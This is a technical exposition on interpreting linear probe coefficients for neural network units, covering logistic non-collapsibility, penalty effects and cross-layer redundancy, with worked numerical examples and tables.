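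The units in the first example don't meet this condition, although they are independent overall. Among past-tense verbs, z is +2 in 88 per cent of cases with x = 0 but in only 78 per cent of cases with x = 1. Verbs with x = 0 need more help from z to end up in the past tense. Stanghellini and Doretti (2018), in *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models*, derive an exact formula for two-valued inputs that shows the consequence. When the effects of x and z simply add up, it reads

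single-unit coefficient = joint coefficient + log RR₀ − log RR₁,

where RR₀ is the share of past-tense verbs with z = +2 divided by the same share among the other verbs, counting only verbs with x = 0. RR₁ is the same ratio for x = 1. Here the formula gives 1 + 2.00 − 2.55 = 0.45. If x and z were independent within each class, the two ratios would be equal and the extra terms would cancel.

For normally distributed activations, the whole set of coefficients has a simple formula. Let the activations have mean vector μ₁ for past-tense verbs and μ₀ for the others, with the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

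−½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀).

Multiplying this out produces the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant, and the ratio of class sizes only changes the constant. The log-odds are therefore linear in the activations, with coefficients

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the units are uncorrelated within each class, Σ is diagonal, and each unit's coefficient is its mean difference divided by its within-class variance, the same as when the unit is analysed alone.

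Take two such units, each with a mean difference of 1 and a within-class variance of 1, and equal numbers of verbs in the two classes. Each unit's logistic coefficient is 1 whether the probe uses one unit or both, but its least-squares coefficient changes. Both units tend to be higher on past-tense verbs, so their correlation across all verbs is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Each unit's correlation with the label is 0.5 / √1.25 = 0.447. The standardised least-squares coefficient therefore falls from 0.447 alone to 0.447 / 1.2 = 0.373 in the joint probe.

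The next table compares this pair with another pair that predicts the label equally well but is uncorrelated across all verbs. All coefficients are standardised, so the logistic coefficient of 1 becomes 1.12.

| Pair of units | Least squares, alone | Least squares, both | Logistic, alone | Logistic, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated across all verbs | 0.447 | 0.447 | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Uncorrelated within each class | 0.447 | 0.373 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

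Least-squares coefficients are stable in the first row and logistic ones in the second. Two units can't satisfy both conditions if each unit's mean differs between the classes. With balanced classes, their overall covariance equals their within-class covariance plus a quarter of the product of their mean differences, and that product isn't zero. So whether uncorrelated units have stable coefficients depends on the type of probe and on whether the correlation is measured overall or within each class. A researcher who uses logistic probes should compute the correlations separately for past-tense verbs and for the rest.

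When activations are normally distributed within each class, with equal covariances and balanced classes, the logistic coefficients equal the standardised least-squares coefficients multiplied by 2 / (1 − V), where V is the share of variance that least squares explains. Adding units to the probe raises V and therefore this factor. In the second row of the table, the increase exactly offsets the fall in each unit's least-squares coefficient when the other unit is added.

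### Average marginal effects

One remedy is to measure effects on the probability scale. The average marginal effect of unit j is the mean, over all verbs, of w_j × p(1 − p), where p is the probe's probability for the verb and p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. This is the average rate at which the probability changes with the unit's activation. For a two-valued unit such as x, researchers usually take the average difference in probability between its two values instead. For x, this difference is 0.111 with or without z.

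In one of Mood's artificial data sets, adding an uncorrelated input raised a coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01, while the average marginal effect barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.142. Averaging is essential for this stability, because the slope at the mean of the inputs, another common summary, rose from 0.157 to 0.251. Least squares on the 0/1 label also gave 0.143, and Mood concludes that a researcher who only wants an average effect doesn't need logistic regression.

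Average marginal effects still depend on which units are analysed, because they change when units overlap, much as least-squares coefficients do. For the pair that is uncorrelated within each class, a unit's average marginal effect on the unstandardised scale falls from 0.20 when it is analysed alone to 0.16 when both units are included, although its logistic coefficient stays at 1. An average marginal effect also reduces a curve to one number, which hides the difference between a unit that matters for verbs whose classification is uncertain and one that slightly shifts the predictions for all verbs.

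Within a single probe, average marginal effects rank units in the same order as the coefficients, because each effect is w_j times the same average of p(1 − p). Non-collapsibility also has little effect on ranks. Mood notes that missing factors unrelated to the inputs do not affect which input in a model has the largest effect. Adding an independent unit to a layer probe would multiply the existing coefficients by roughly the same factor, which would preserve their order but could change which units pass a fixed cut-off, such as an absolute coefficient above 0.5.

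Single-unit coefficients come from separate probes, so each shrinks by its own factor. In the first example, the standardised coefficients of x and z are 0.50 and 2.00 when one probe uses both units, but 0.23 and 1.91 when each unit has its own probe. The coefficient of x shrinks far more because its probe omits z, the stronger unit. This exaggerates the gap between the two units but keeps their order, and by Mood's formula the same is true of the order of independent units in general.

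### The Karlson-Holm-Breen comparison

When units overlap, a logistic coefficient changes partly because of rescaling and partly because the units share information. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, simulated 1,372 combinations of sample size and effect strength and found that these two effects can reinforce or offset each other. The total change can therefore overstate or understate the overlap.

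Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, proposed a way to separate the parts. To compare unit x alone with x and z together, a researcher

1. predicts z from x by least squares and keeps the residual, the part of z that x does not linearly predict;
2. fits a logistic probe on x and this residual (the reduced model);
3. fits a logistic probe on x and z (the full model).

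The two probes make identical predictions because z is the residual plus a multiple of x and a constant. They therefore leave the same uncertainty, and their coefficients are on the same scale. In the reduced model, x's coefficient reflects everything x shares with z, as it would in a single-unit probe. The difference between x's coefficients in the two probes is due to shared information, and the difference between its coefficients in the ordinary single-unit probe and the reduced model is due to rescaling.

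In the first example, x and z are independent, so the residual is z itself. Both models give x a coefficient of 1, so the whole change from 0.45 to 1 comes from rescaling. For the pair that is uncorrelated within each class, the reduced model gives x a coefficient of 1.2 and the full model gives 1. The logistic coefficient stays at exactly 1 when z is added because rescaling raises it by 0.2 and shared information lowers it by 0.2.

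Williams and Jorgensen (2023), in *Comparing logit & probit coefficients between nested models*, found such an offset in survey data on 1,372 voters in the 2008 American presidential election. Being white had a coefficient of −2.32 for voting for Obama. Adding age, income and attitudes to George W. Bush and to feminists to the regression reduced it to −2.13, a drop of only 8 per cent. The reduced model gave −3.51, so the drop due to shared information was 39 per cent. Least squares also showed a drop of 39 per cent, from −0.44 to −0.27.

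The same calculation applies to unit A in the earlier example with three correlated units, if the activations are normally distributed with the same covariances in both classes.

| A's coefficient | Alone | With its layer | With the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.25 |
| Logistic | 1.33 | 0.77 | −0.84 |
| Logistic, on the whole set's scale | 1.68 | 0.93 | −0.84 |

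Judged by the ordinary logistic coefficients, A looks slightly more important in the whole set than in its layer (0.84 against 0.77 in absolute size). On a common scale, A looks less important in the whole set, as it does in least squares. Between the first and last columns, rescaling accounts for a rise of 0.34 and shared information for a fall of 2.51.

Comparing three unit sets requires one scale for all of them. Breen, Karlson and Holm make this easier in *A note on a reformulation of the KHB method* by revising the original procedure, which compares two models at a time. Schuster and colleagues caution that rescaling methods are only approximate for logistic regression. Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021) also state in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* that the method assumes no interaction. For a probe, this means that a unit's effect on the log-odds must not depend on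 the activations of other units.

The reduced and full models make the same predictions only if the researcher fits both without a penalty on the coefficients. A penalty affects a unit and its residual differently, so the two models make different predictions and their coefficients are no longer on the same scale. This is a problem for large probes, because a probe with more units than labelled verbs needs a penalty.

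## How penalties, scaling and the number of units change coefficients

A penalty makes large coefficients costly during training. The probe then minimises

loss + λ₁ Σ|w_j| + ½ λ₂ Σ w_j².

The loss is an average over the labelled verbs. For logistic regression it is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct label, and for least squares it is half the squared error. Setting λ₂ to zero leaves only the L1 penalty (the lasso), and setting λ₁ to zero leaves only the L2 penalty (ridge regression). The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, uses both. Papers write these formulas with different constants, and some sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so a λ of 0.01 can be a much stronger penalty in one study than in another.

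### More units than labelled examples

If a probe has at least as many units as there are verbs, some set of coefficients will, barring exact coincidences in the activations, give every past-tense verb a log-odds of +1 and every other verb −1. Each doubling of these coefficients makes every correct label more probable, so training without a penalty never reaches a best value. Statisticians say in this case that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist, meaning that at least one coefficient is infinite (*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, 2023).

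A probe can lack finite coefficients well before its units outnumber the verbs. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) proved that, for normally distributed inputs, large data sets almost never have a finite solution once the ratio of units to examples passes a sharp threshold. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the activations, the threshold is one unit for every two verbs. Informative activations lower it. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of input distributions. By this rule, 1,000 verbs are too few for the 768 units of one BERT-base layer. A single-unit probe on the same verbs has a finite coefficient unless a cut-off on that unit perfectly separates the two classes.

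A penalty always produces finite coefficients, but it also determines their size. If a unit is +1 on every past-tense verb and −1 on every other verb, its logistic coefficient under an L2 penalty solves 1 / (1 + e^w) = λ₂w. The coefficient is 1.6 if the researcher chooses λ₂ = 0.1, 3.4 for 0.01 and 5.2 for 0.001. All three probes are 100 per cent accurate, and the data determine only the sign of the coefficient.

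When there are many units, the penalty also determines how weight is distributed among them. The whole-model probe of Cavus and colleagues has 348,160 inputs and at most 2,000 examples per data set, so its coefficients can change in at least 346,160 independent directions without changing the log-odds of any training example. Among coefficient vectors that make the same predictions on these examples, the L2 penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads weight over many units. The L1 penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which concentrates weight on a few.

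### L2 penalties divide the weight among similar units

For standardised units and least squares, the L2 penalty turns the equations Rβ = r into (R + λ₂I)β = r, where I is the identity matrix. If the probe contains k identical units, each with correlation r with the label, every one of them gets

β = r / (k + λ₂).

With r = 0.6 and λ₂ = 0.5, a unit on its own gets a coefficient of 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40. If the larger unit set contains three copies of it, each of the four gets 0.6 / 4.5 = 0.13. The split is equal for any positive λ₂, and a tiny λ₂ gives each of the four a coefficient close to 0.15. Zou and Hastie prove that any strictly convex penalty, which includes L2 and the elastic net, gives identical predictors identical coefficients.

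This can reverse a ranking. An added unit with r = 0.3 that is uncorrelated with the others has a coefficient of 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.20, whether the probe has one copy of the stronger unit or four. It ranks second when there is one copy and first when there are four, although it predicts the label far less well than any of the copies.

An L2 penalty can also undo a sign change. The next table uses units A, B and C again. Unit A had a coefficient of 0.50 alone and −0.25 in the whole set.

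| λ₂ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.050 |

A's coefficient passes through zero at λ₂ = 0.16. When λ₂ is very large, the correlations between units have little effect, and the solution approaches r / λ₂. The coefficients are then tiny, but their ratios are those of the single-unit coefficients (0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 here). Zou and Hastie show that their rescaled elastic net likewise approaches the single-unit coefficients, with the small ones set to zero. A heavily penalised whole-model probe can therefore rank units almost as if each had been fitted alone.

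### L1 penalties choose among similar units

The L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is, so a unit's coefficient stays at zero unless the unit's correlation with the probe's remaining error exceeds λ₁ in absolute value. If a standardised unit is the only one in a least-squares probe and has a positive correlation r with the target, its coefficient is r − λ₁ when r exceeds λ₁ and zero otherwise.

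Suppose two units have correlations of 0.60 and 0.59 with the label and 0.99 with each other, and λ₁ = 0.1. Probed separately, they get coefficients of 0.50 and 0.49. In a joint probe, the first unit keeps its coefficient of 0.50, but the second gets exactly zero because its correlation with the remaining error is 0.59 − 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.095, just below the threshold of 0.1 set by the penalty. If the sample instead shows correlations of 0.59 for the first unit and 0.60 for the second, the second gets 0.50 and the first gets zero. When the true correlations are 0.60 and 0.59, about one in five samples of 100 verbs will reverse their order.

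If the two units are identical, the L1 solution isn't unique. Any split of the 0.50 into two non-negative parts is equally good, as Zou and Hastie point out, so the resulting split depends on the details of the training software.

For the same pair of units, the other penalties give very different answers:

| Penalty | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| L2, λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
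| L1, λ₁ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Elastic net, both 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The elastic net can still drop weak units, but it tends to keep or drop similar units together. Zou and Hastie call this the grouping effect. On the scale used here, their theorem bounds the gap between the coefficients of two units, provided both have the same sign:

|β_i − β_j| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂.

The guarantee can be weak. For ρ = 0.99 and λ₂ = 0.1, the bound is 1.4, which rules out almost nothing, although the actual gap in the table is only 0.09. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 for these two units would require a λ₂ of at least 1.4. An elastic net with a very small λ₂ can behave much like the lasso.

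The L1 penalty also limits how many units can have a nonzero score. Zou and Hastie note that when units outnumber examples, the lasso selects at most as many units as there are examples. With 2,000 examples and 348,160 neurons, more than 99 per cent of the neurons must score zero, regardless of what they encode.

Gao and colleagues chose an L1 penalty because they expected a small subset of neurons to drive hallucination and the penalty to leave out redundant neurons. It probably does, but a neuron dropped as redundant may be as informative as the one the probe keeps. An L1 probe can also return a short list when thousands of neurons share the signal, so a short list can't confirm that only a small subset drives hallucination. When Cavus and colleagues refitted such probes with an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the neurons chosen with L1 stayed among the top-ranked neurons.

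### When L1 finds the right units

Suppose a few units determine the label through a linear formula, and all the others have a true coefficient of zero. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) studied when the lasso selects exactly the units that determine the label, and gives their coefficients the correct signs, as the data grow. They proved that the "Irrepresentable Condition" is sufficient and almost necessary for this when the number of units is fixed.

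The condition uses a least-squares regression that predicts an irrelevant unit from the relevant ones. Each weight in this regression is multiplied by the sign of the corresponding relevant unit's true coefficient, and the results are added up. The absolute value of the sum must be below 1 for every irrelevant unit in the probe.

For example, let units 1 and 2 be uncorrelated, each with a true coefficient of 0.5, and let unit 3 be irrelevant but correlated at 0.6 with both. The sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. Unit 3 has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 with the label, higher than the 0.5 for units 1 and 2. The lasso keeps only unit 3 when λ₁ is between 0.35 and 0.6, and keeps all three units when λ₁ is below 0.35. No positive λ₁ selects only units 1 and 2, and more data wouldn't help. If unit 3 correlated at only 0.4 with each of the others, the sum would be 0.8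 and the lasso would leave it out at every λ₁ above zero.

The condition gets harder to meet as the unit set grows, because each added unit must also satisfy it. A more basic problem for probes is that Zhao and Yu assume a linear model with a true set of predictors, while a network may encode tense in many overlapping units, none more correct than the rest. Their theorem also covers least squares, not logistic regression. It is best read as a warning that a non-zero L1 coefficient may not identify a correct predictor even when one exists.

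### Neither a retuned nor a fixed penalty makes unit sets comparable

Most researchers choose λ by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out data. If they do this separately for each unit set, the change in units and the change in λ both affect a unit's coefficient. The table shows how much this can affect unit A's coefficient.

| Penalty | Alone | With its layer | With the whole set |
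|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.25 |
| L2, λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| L2, λ₂ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| L1, λ₁ = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0 |

A probe can fit noise more easily with a larger set of units, so tuning will often choose a stronger penalty for it. If tuning picks λ₂ = 0.1 for the layer and 0.5 for the whole set, A's coefficient falls from 0.26 in the layer to 0.09 in the whole set, and A appears to be a weaker tense unit of the same kind. If λ₂ is 0.1 for both, A's coefficient in the whole set is slightly negative, and with the L1 penalty it is zero.

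Keeping λ fixed doesn't solve the problem, because the same λ has different effects in different unit sets. In the example with identical units, λ₂ = 0.5 shrinks the coefficient of a lone unit from 0.60 to 0.40. Four copies get coefficients of 0.13 each, which add up to 0.53, so the signal they share shrinks much less. Raising λ₂ to 2 for the four copies brings their total back to 0.40, but it also cuts the coefficient of the uncorrelated unit with r = 0.3, which needed no correction, from 0.20 to 0.10.

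L1 has a related problem, because the largest chance correlation grows with the number of units. With 2,000 examples and units that are unrelated to the label and to each other, it is about 0.08 among 768 units and about 0.11 among 348,160. At λ₁ = 0.1, a layer probe would almost never select any of these units, while a whole-model probe would select about three. Zhao and Yu's theorems require the penalty to rise with the number of predictors, and if the noise is normally distributed, it must rise somewhat faster than the square root of the logarithm of that number.

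Tuning λ₁ for accuracy doesn't reliably select the right units. Zhao and Yu cite a 2004 result by Leng and others that, even with uncorrelated predictors, the λ₁ that gives the best coefficient estimates does not consistently select the true model.

The same software setting can apply different penalties to data sets of different sizes. Cavus and colleagues used C = 1.0 on all their data sets. In their software, C multiplies the summed loss, so this setting corresponds to λ₁ = 1 / n on an averaged loss with n examples. A data set with 500 usable examples therefore gets a penalty four times as strong as one with 2,000. The safest way to compare unit sets is to fit a probe on each over a range of penalties and report whether each unit's sign and rank hold across the range.

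### Penalties on unstandardised activations

Rescaling a unit's activations rescales its coefficient, and with a penalty it also changes the probe's predictions. A unit with a small standard deviation s needs a larger raw coefficient to have the same effect on the prediction, and a larger coefficient incurs a larger penalty. In terms of standardised coefficients, the effective penalty strength is λ₂ / s² for L2 and λ₁ / s for L1.

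The next table shows two uncorrelated units that each correlate at 0.5 with the label. Their standard deviations are 0.1 and 2.

| Penalty on raw coefficients | Raw, s = 0.1 | Raw, s = 2 | Standardised, s = 0.1 | Standardised, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L2, λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| L2, λ₂ = 10 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.0005 | 0.14 |
| L1, λ₁ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.45 |

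The two units are equally informative, but under every penalty in the table the probe relies almost entirely on the one with the larger activations. Ranking the units by raw coefficients puts the small-scale unit first when λ₂ is below 0.2 and the large-scale unit first when it is above 0.2.

In a probe on one layer, a scale shared by all units matters little because tuning λ can compensate for it. A whole-model probe, however, uses one λ for all layers. If activations in layer 30 vary ten times as much as those in layer 3, an L2 penalty is a hundred times larger for layer 3 for the same contribution to the prediction. The probe could then put nearly all its weight on layer 30 even if both layers encoded tense equally well, and the researcher might conclude that the network represents tense in its later layers.

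Zou and Hastie avoid this by standardising all predictors before fitting a model. Standardising is also a choice, since it gives a unit that barely varies the same variance as one that varies a lot, even if the small variation is mostly noise.

A different approach measures each neuron by its share of its layer's output. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* to look for neurons linked to invented references in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers and 1,769,472 feed-forward neurons. For each neuron, they multiplied the size of its activation by the length of its output weight vector, then divided by the length of the layer's whole output vector. The division removes differences in overall scale between layers. However, some neurons' shares can still vary much more than others', and the penalty will favour those neurons unless the researcher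 also standardises the shares. That may be defensible if the aim is to find neurons with large effects on the layer's output, which is different from finding those that carry the most information.

### Linguistic correlation analysis and its grid search

Dalvi and colleagues were early users of the elastic net in neuron analysis. They wanted to find both single specialised neurons and groups of neurons that share a property, and they expected the L1 term to pick out the single neurons and the L2 term to pick out the groups. They studied recurrent translation and language models, the standard designs before transformers, and trained probes on 20,000 sentences for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging.

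Their ranking by absolute weight covers one label at a time, such as "noun". To combine the lists for all the labels in a task, they proceed in steps:

1. For each label, take neurons from the top of its list until they account for a small percentage of the label's total absolute weight.
2. Put all the neurons found this way at the head of the overall ranking.
3. Raise the percentage a little, append any neurons not yet in the ranking, and continue up to 100 per cent.

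Dalvi and colleagues also use the cumulative weight to measure how widely the network spreads a property. They count the neurons that make up the first 25 per cent of a label's weight, and find several dozen for nouns and verbs but only a couple for the names of months. These counts depend on the penalty. If 40 identical neurons encoded a property, an L2 probe would weight them equally, giving a count of ten, while an L1 probe could put all the weight on one neuron, giving a count of one. The comparison between nouns and months is more reliable than either count, because both counts come from a probe with the same penalty.

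They chose the penalty with a grid search on English part-of-speech tagging, trying nine values each for λ₁ and λ₂. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for some of the 81 combinations.

| | λ₂ = 0 | λ₂ = 0.00001 | λ₂ = 0.001 | λ₂ = 0.01 | λ₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = 0 | 94.01 | 94.01 | 93.71 | 91.28 | 80.51 |
| λ₁ = 0.00001 | 93.41 | 93.40 | 93.09 | 90.99 | 80.31 |
| λ₁ = 0.0001 | 90.87 | 90.87 | 90.66 | 89.01 | 78.81 |
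| λ₁ = 0.001 | 82.80 | 82.80 | 82.71 | 81.80 | 67.00 |

They settled on 0.00001 for both and used these values in all their experiments. Accuracy didn't determine the choice, since seven settings tie for the highest accuracy, 94.01, including the one with no penalty. In all, 24 settings lie between 93.09 and 94.01. They include pure L1 penalties, pure L2 penalties and mixtures of the two, with λ₂ ranging from zero to 0.001. As the examples with two and four units show, such penalties can rank the same units quite differently while the predictions hardly change. The grid records only accuracy, so we can't tell from it how much the 24 rankings differ.

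Fan and colleagues compared the neuron rankings from L1, L2 and elastic-net probes fitted to the same BERT activations, with each λ set to 0.01. The top neurons of the L1 and elastic-net probes overlapped by up to 64 per cent, but those of the L2 probe overlapped by at most 29 per cent with any other method's. They then trained new, unpenalised probes on the top 100 neurons from each ranking. Accuracy was 96 per cent with the L1 neurons, 98 per cent with the L2 neurons and 92 per cent with 100 neurons picked at random. The L2 ranking did better than the L1 ranking on this test, but the difference is small given how little the two lists overlap, and the random result shows that high accuracy is easy to reach on this test.

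Dalvi and colleagues tested their ranking by keeping the trained probe, setting all but a fifth of the neurons to zero and measuring accuracy again. For English parts of speech in the translation model, the probe scored 84.1 per cent with the top fifth and 21.5 per cent with the bottom fifth. This seems to support the ranking more strongly, but the test is partly circular, because removing the inputs with the largest weights is bound to hurt the probe that assigned those weights. When they trained new probes on each fifth, the gap shrank, with the top fifth scoring 91.2 per cent and the bottom fifth 87.2, compared with 93.5 for all neurons. Both fifths scored below the 91.6 per cent achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag. Still, the neurons at the bottom of the ranking clearly carry much of the information, and the probe trained on all neurons gave them small weights because the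 same information was available from other neurons.

If accuracy can't choose among rankings, some other preference has to. Durrani and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, found choosing λ by hand "cumbersome and error-prone" and replaced it with a score:

S = 0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_none − A_λ).

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies when it keeps only the top or bottom fifth of the neurons. A_none is its accuracy without a penalty, and A_λ is its accuracy with the penalty under test. The first term raises the score when the penalty concentrates the probe's accuracy in the top neurons, and the second lowers the score when the penalty reduces overall accuracy. A setting that lowers overall accuracy by two points still scores higher if it widens the gap between top and bottom by more than two points.

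Chen and colleagues choose the penalty by balancing how well the probe separates correct from invented references against the share of neurons with non-zero weights. Like the score of Durrani and colleagues, this makes the search for a penalty repeatable. But both criteria favour concentrated solutions by design, so a finding that a few neurons suffice for a task partly reflects the rule used to choose the penalty.

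## Why units overlap within a layer and across layers

The examples so far assumed correlations between units. In a trained network, these correlations arise mainly because units in the same layer respond to the same properties of the text and each layer passes most of its hidden state to the next.

### Shared properties within a layer

Suppose each unit's activation is a weighted sum of independent properties of the verb, plus its own noise. The correlation between two units is then the product of their correlations with each property, summed over all the properties. Two units that each correlate at 0.5 with tense and share nothing else have a correlation of 0.25. Units A and B correlate at 0.8, so they must share something else. If both also correlate at 0.74 with how common the verb is, their correlation is 0.25 + 0.55 = 0.80.

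Now suppose B's activation falls for common verbs instead of rising. B still correlates at 0.5 with tense, but its correlation with A becomes 0.25 − 0.55 = −0.30. A least-squares probe trained on both units then gives each a coefficient of 0.5 / (1 − 0.30) = 0.71, compared with 0.28 before, because adding the two activations cancels the effect of word frequency. A unit's joint coefficient depends partly on properties that the researcher didn't label.

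Such mixtures are to be expected in the hidden state, since a property can correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of dimensions. The property is then spread across many dimensions, each of which also carries a little of many other properties.

Feed-forward neurons start from weighted sums of the hidden state, so neurons with similar weights tend to have similar activations. A layer also has more neurons than the hidden state has dimensions. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, each of a layer's 11,008 neurons applies the activation function to a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers, so at least 6,912 of these sums are exact linear combinations of the others. Only the nonlinear activation function, applied to each sum separately, keeps the activations from having the same exact redundancy.

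Training can add to the overlap. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, attribute some of the redundancy in language models to their large number of parameters and to dropout, which switches off random units during training. If only one unit encoded tense, the network would lose that information whenever dropout switched the unit off, so dropout favours networks that encode tense in several units.

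### The residual stream

In most current language models, each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives:

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1)).

Each layer adds its output to a running sum that researchers call the residual stream. For example, the value of dimension 300 after layer 11 is its value after layer 10 plus whatever layer 11 adds to it.

For example, let a dimension have variance 1, and let each layer add an independent update with variance 0.1. After k layers the variance is 1 + 0.1k, while the covariance with the starting value is still 1. The correlation with the starting value is therefore

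1 / √(1 + 0.1k),

which is 0.95 after one layer, 0.82 after five and 0.71 after ten. As the sum grows, updates of the same size matter less. The correlation between the tenth layer and the eleventh is √(2.0 / 2.1) = 0.98.

Real updates aren't fully independent of the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares the direction of each update with that of the stream using cosine similarity. A value of zero suggests the layer adds something new, a negative value that it erases something, and a positive value that it strengthens what is already there. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds values near zero in the middle layers of most models it tests. In later layers the updates get smaller and point more in the stream's direction, which makes neighbouring layers even more alike than in the example.

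Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured the similarity between all pairs of layers in 16 language models and condensed it into one number. This "effective depth" is 1 if all L layers are identical and L if they are unrelated. Because updates accumulate from layer to layer, it equals only 2L / (L + 1) even if the updates are uncorrelated, which is less than 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the 16 models scored 20 to 44 per cent below that value, and Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to correlations between the updates. They caution that a low effective depth does not mean that the model leaves layers unused. Their similarity measure ignores rotations of the hidden state, so it describes whole layers and doesn't give the correlation between single dimensions.

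*Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) measures linear dependence among layers 32 to 64 of an OLMo-2 model. The strongest shared pattern has a weight of 0.65 out of 1, and the next has 0.17. The calculation does not subtract each unit's mean, so part of the strongest pattern could be a constant offset, which would not affect a probe.

The overlap between layers also depends on the network's design. In *DepthBench* (2026), deep layers become increasingly similar under most designs, but they stay distinct in models with hyper-connections or attention residuals, which replace the plain running sum with more flexible links between layers.

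The running sum can also turn an earlier copy of a dimension into a suppressor. Suppose a dimension contains no information about tense after layer 4, and layer 5 adds an update of variance 0.1 that correlates at 0.9 with the past tense. After layer 5, the dimension correlates at only 0.27 with the label, because most of its variance still comes from the layer-4 value. A joint probe can recover the update by subtracting the layer-4 value from the layer-5 value.

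| | Dimension after layer 4 | Dimension after layer 5 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0 | 0.27 | 0 and 0.07 |
| Both, no penalty | −2.85 | 2.98 | 0.81 |
| Both, L2 with λ₂ = 0.1 | −0.86 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

The layer-4 unit gets a large coefficient even though the tense information first appears in layer 5. Anyone who ranks units by absolute weight would list it as a tense unit.

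Feed-forward neurons have no running sum of this kind. Neuron 300 in layer 10 and neuron 300 in layer 11 have separate weights and share only an index. But both take their input from nearly the same residual stream. If two neurons one layer apart weight the stream in the same way, their weighted sums will correlate about as strongly as the stream does between those layers. Neurons with unrelated weights may hardly correlate. The inputs to a whole-model probe on hidden states therefore include a near-copy of almost every unit, while the inputs to one on feed-forward neurons include near-copies only where the network has learned similar neurons in several layers.

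### Early units and their downstream effects

Later activations also depend on earlier ones because the network computes them from those activations. Suppose unit E in layer 3 responds to the ending of the verb and correlates at 0.6 with the past tense. Unit L in layer 8 picks up E's signal from the stream and adds evidence from other words, such as "yesterday". It correlates at 0.8 with the label and at 0.75 with E. In a joint probe, E's coefficient is

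(0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0,

and L keeps its 0.8. A joint coefficient describes a change in E with L held fixed, but in the network a change in E also changes L. The probe therefore scores an early unit by what it adds linearly beyond its own downstream effects.

In this example, E's score of zero is correct as a statement about prediction, because E's activation adds nothing once L's is known. But layer 3 still contains information about tense. A probe on layer 3 alone could use E's full correlation of 0.6, and L gets part of its signal from E. A whole layer can also score zero despite containing tense information. If later layers preserve layer 3's tense information and add to it, a whole-model probe doesn't need layer 3.

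### Measured redundancy

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, measured the overlap between units in BERT-base and in XLNet-base, a model of the same size that learned to predict words in varying orders. They recorded all 9,984 hidden-state dimensions of each model on about 44,000 tokens and grouped units whose activations were correlated. Then they kept one random unit from each group and trained new classifiers on those units. They could drop 85 per cent of the units in BERT and 92 per cent in XLNet without losing accuracy.

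At this setting, units can be grouped with absolute correlations as low as about 0.3, so most of the dropped units were not close copies of the ones kept. About 95 per cent of the groups contained only units from the same layer or adjacent layers when the limit was raised to about 0.7. This is consistent with a residual stream in which similarity decreases with distance between layers, although single-unit groups would inflate the percentage if counted, since each lies in one layer by definition. The models' final two layers were much less similar to each other than other adjacent layers were, which Dalvi and colleagues attribute to the last layer's specialisation in the training task.

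They also compared probes trained on each layer with a joint probe trained on all layers. For word-level tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, the probes for up to 11 of BERT's 13 layers came within 1 per cent of the joint probe's accuracy. No single-layer BERT probe came that close on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The number of layers that hold a property in usable form therefore varies greatly between properties.

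Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted pairs of feed-forward neurons in the same layer that had an absolute correlation of at least 0.8. They recorded the first, middle and last layers of two models on a set of yes-or-no questions. At full precision, Llama-2-7B had 21,644 such pairs, or about one in 8,400 of the roughly 182 million pairs in its three layers. Phi-2, a smaller model with 10,240 feed-forward neurons per layer, had 907,352, or about one in 170.

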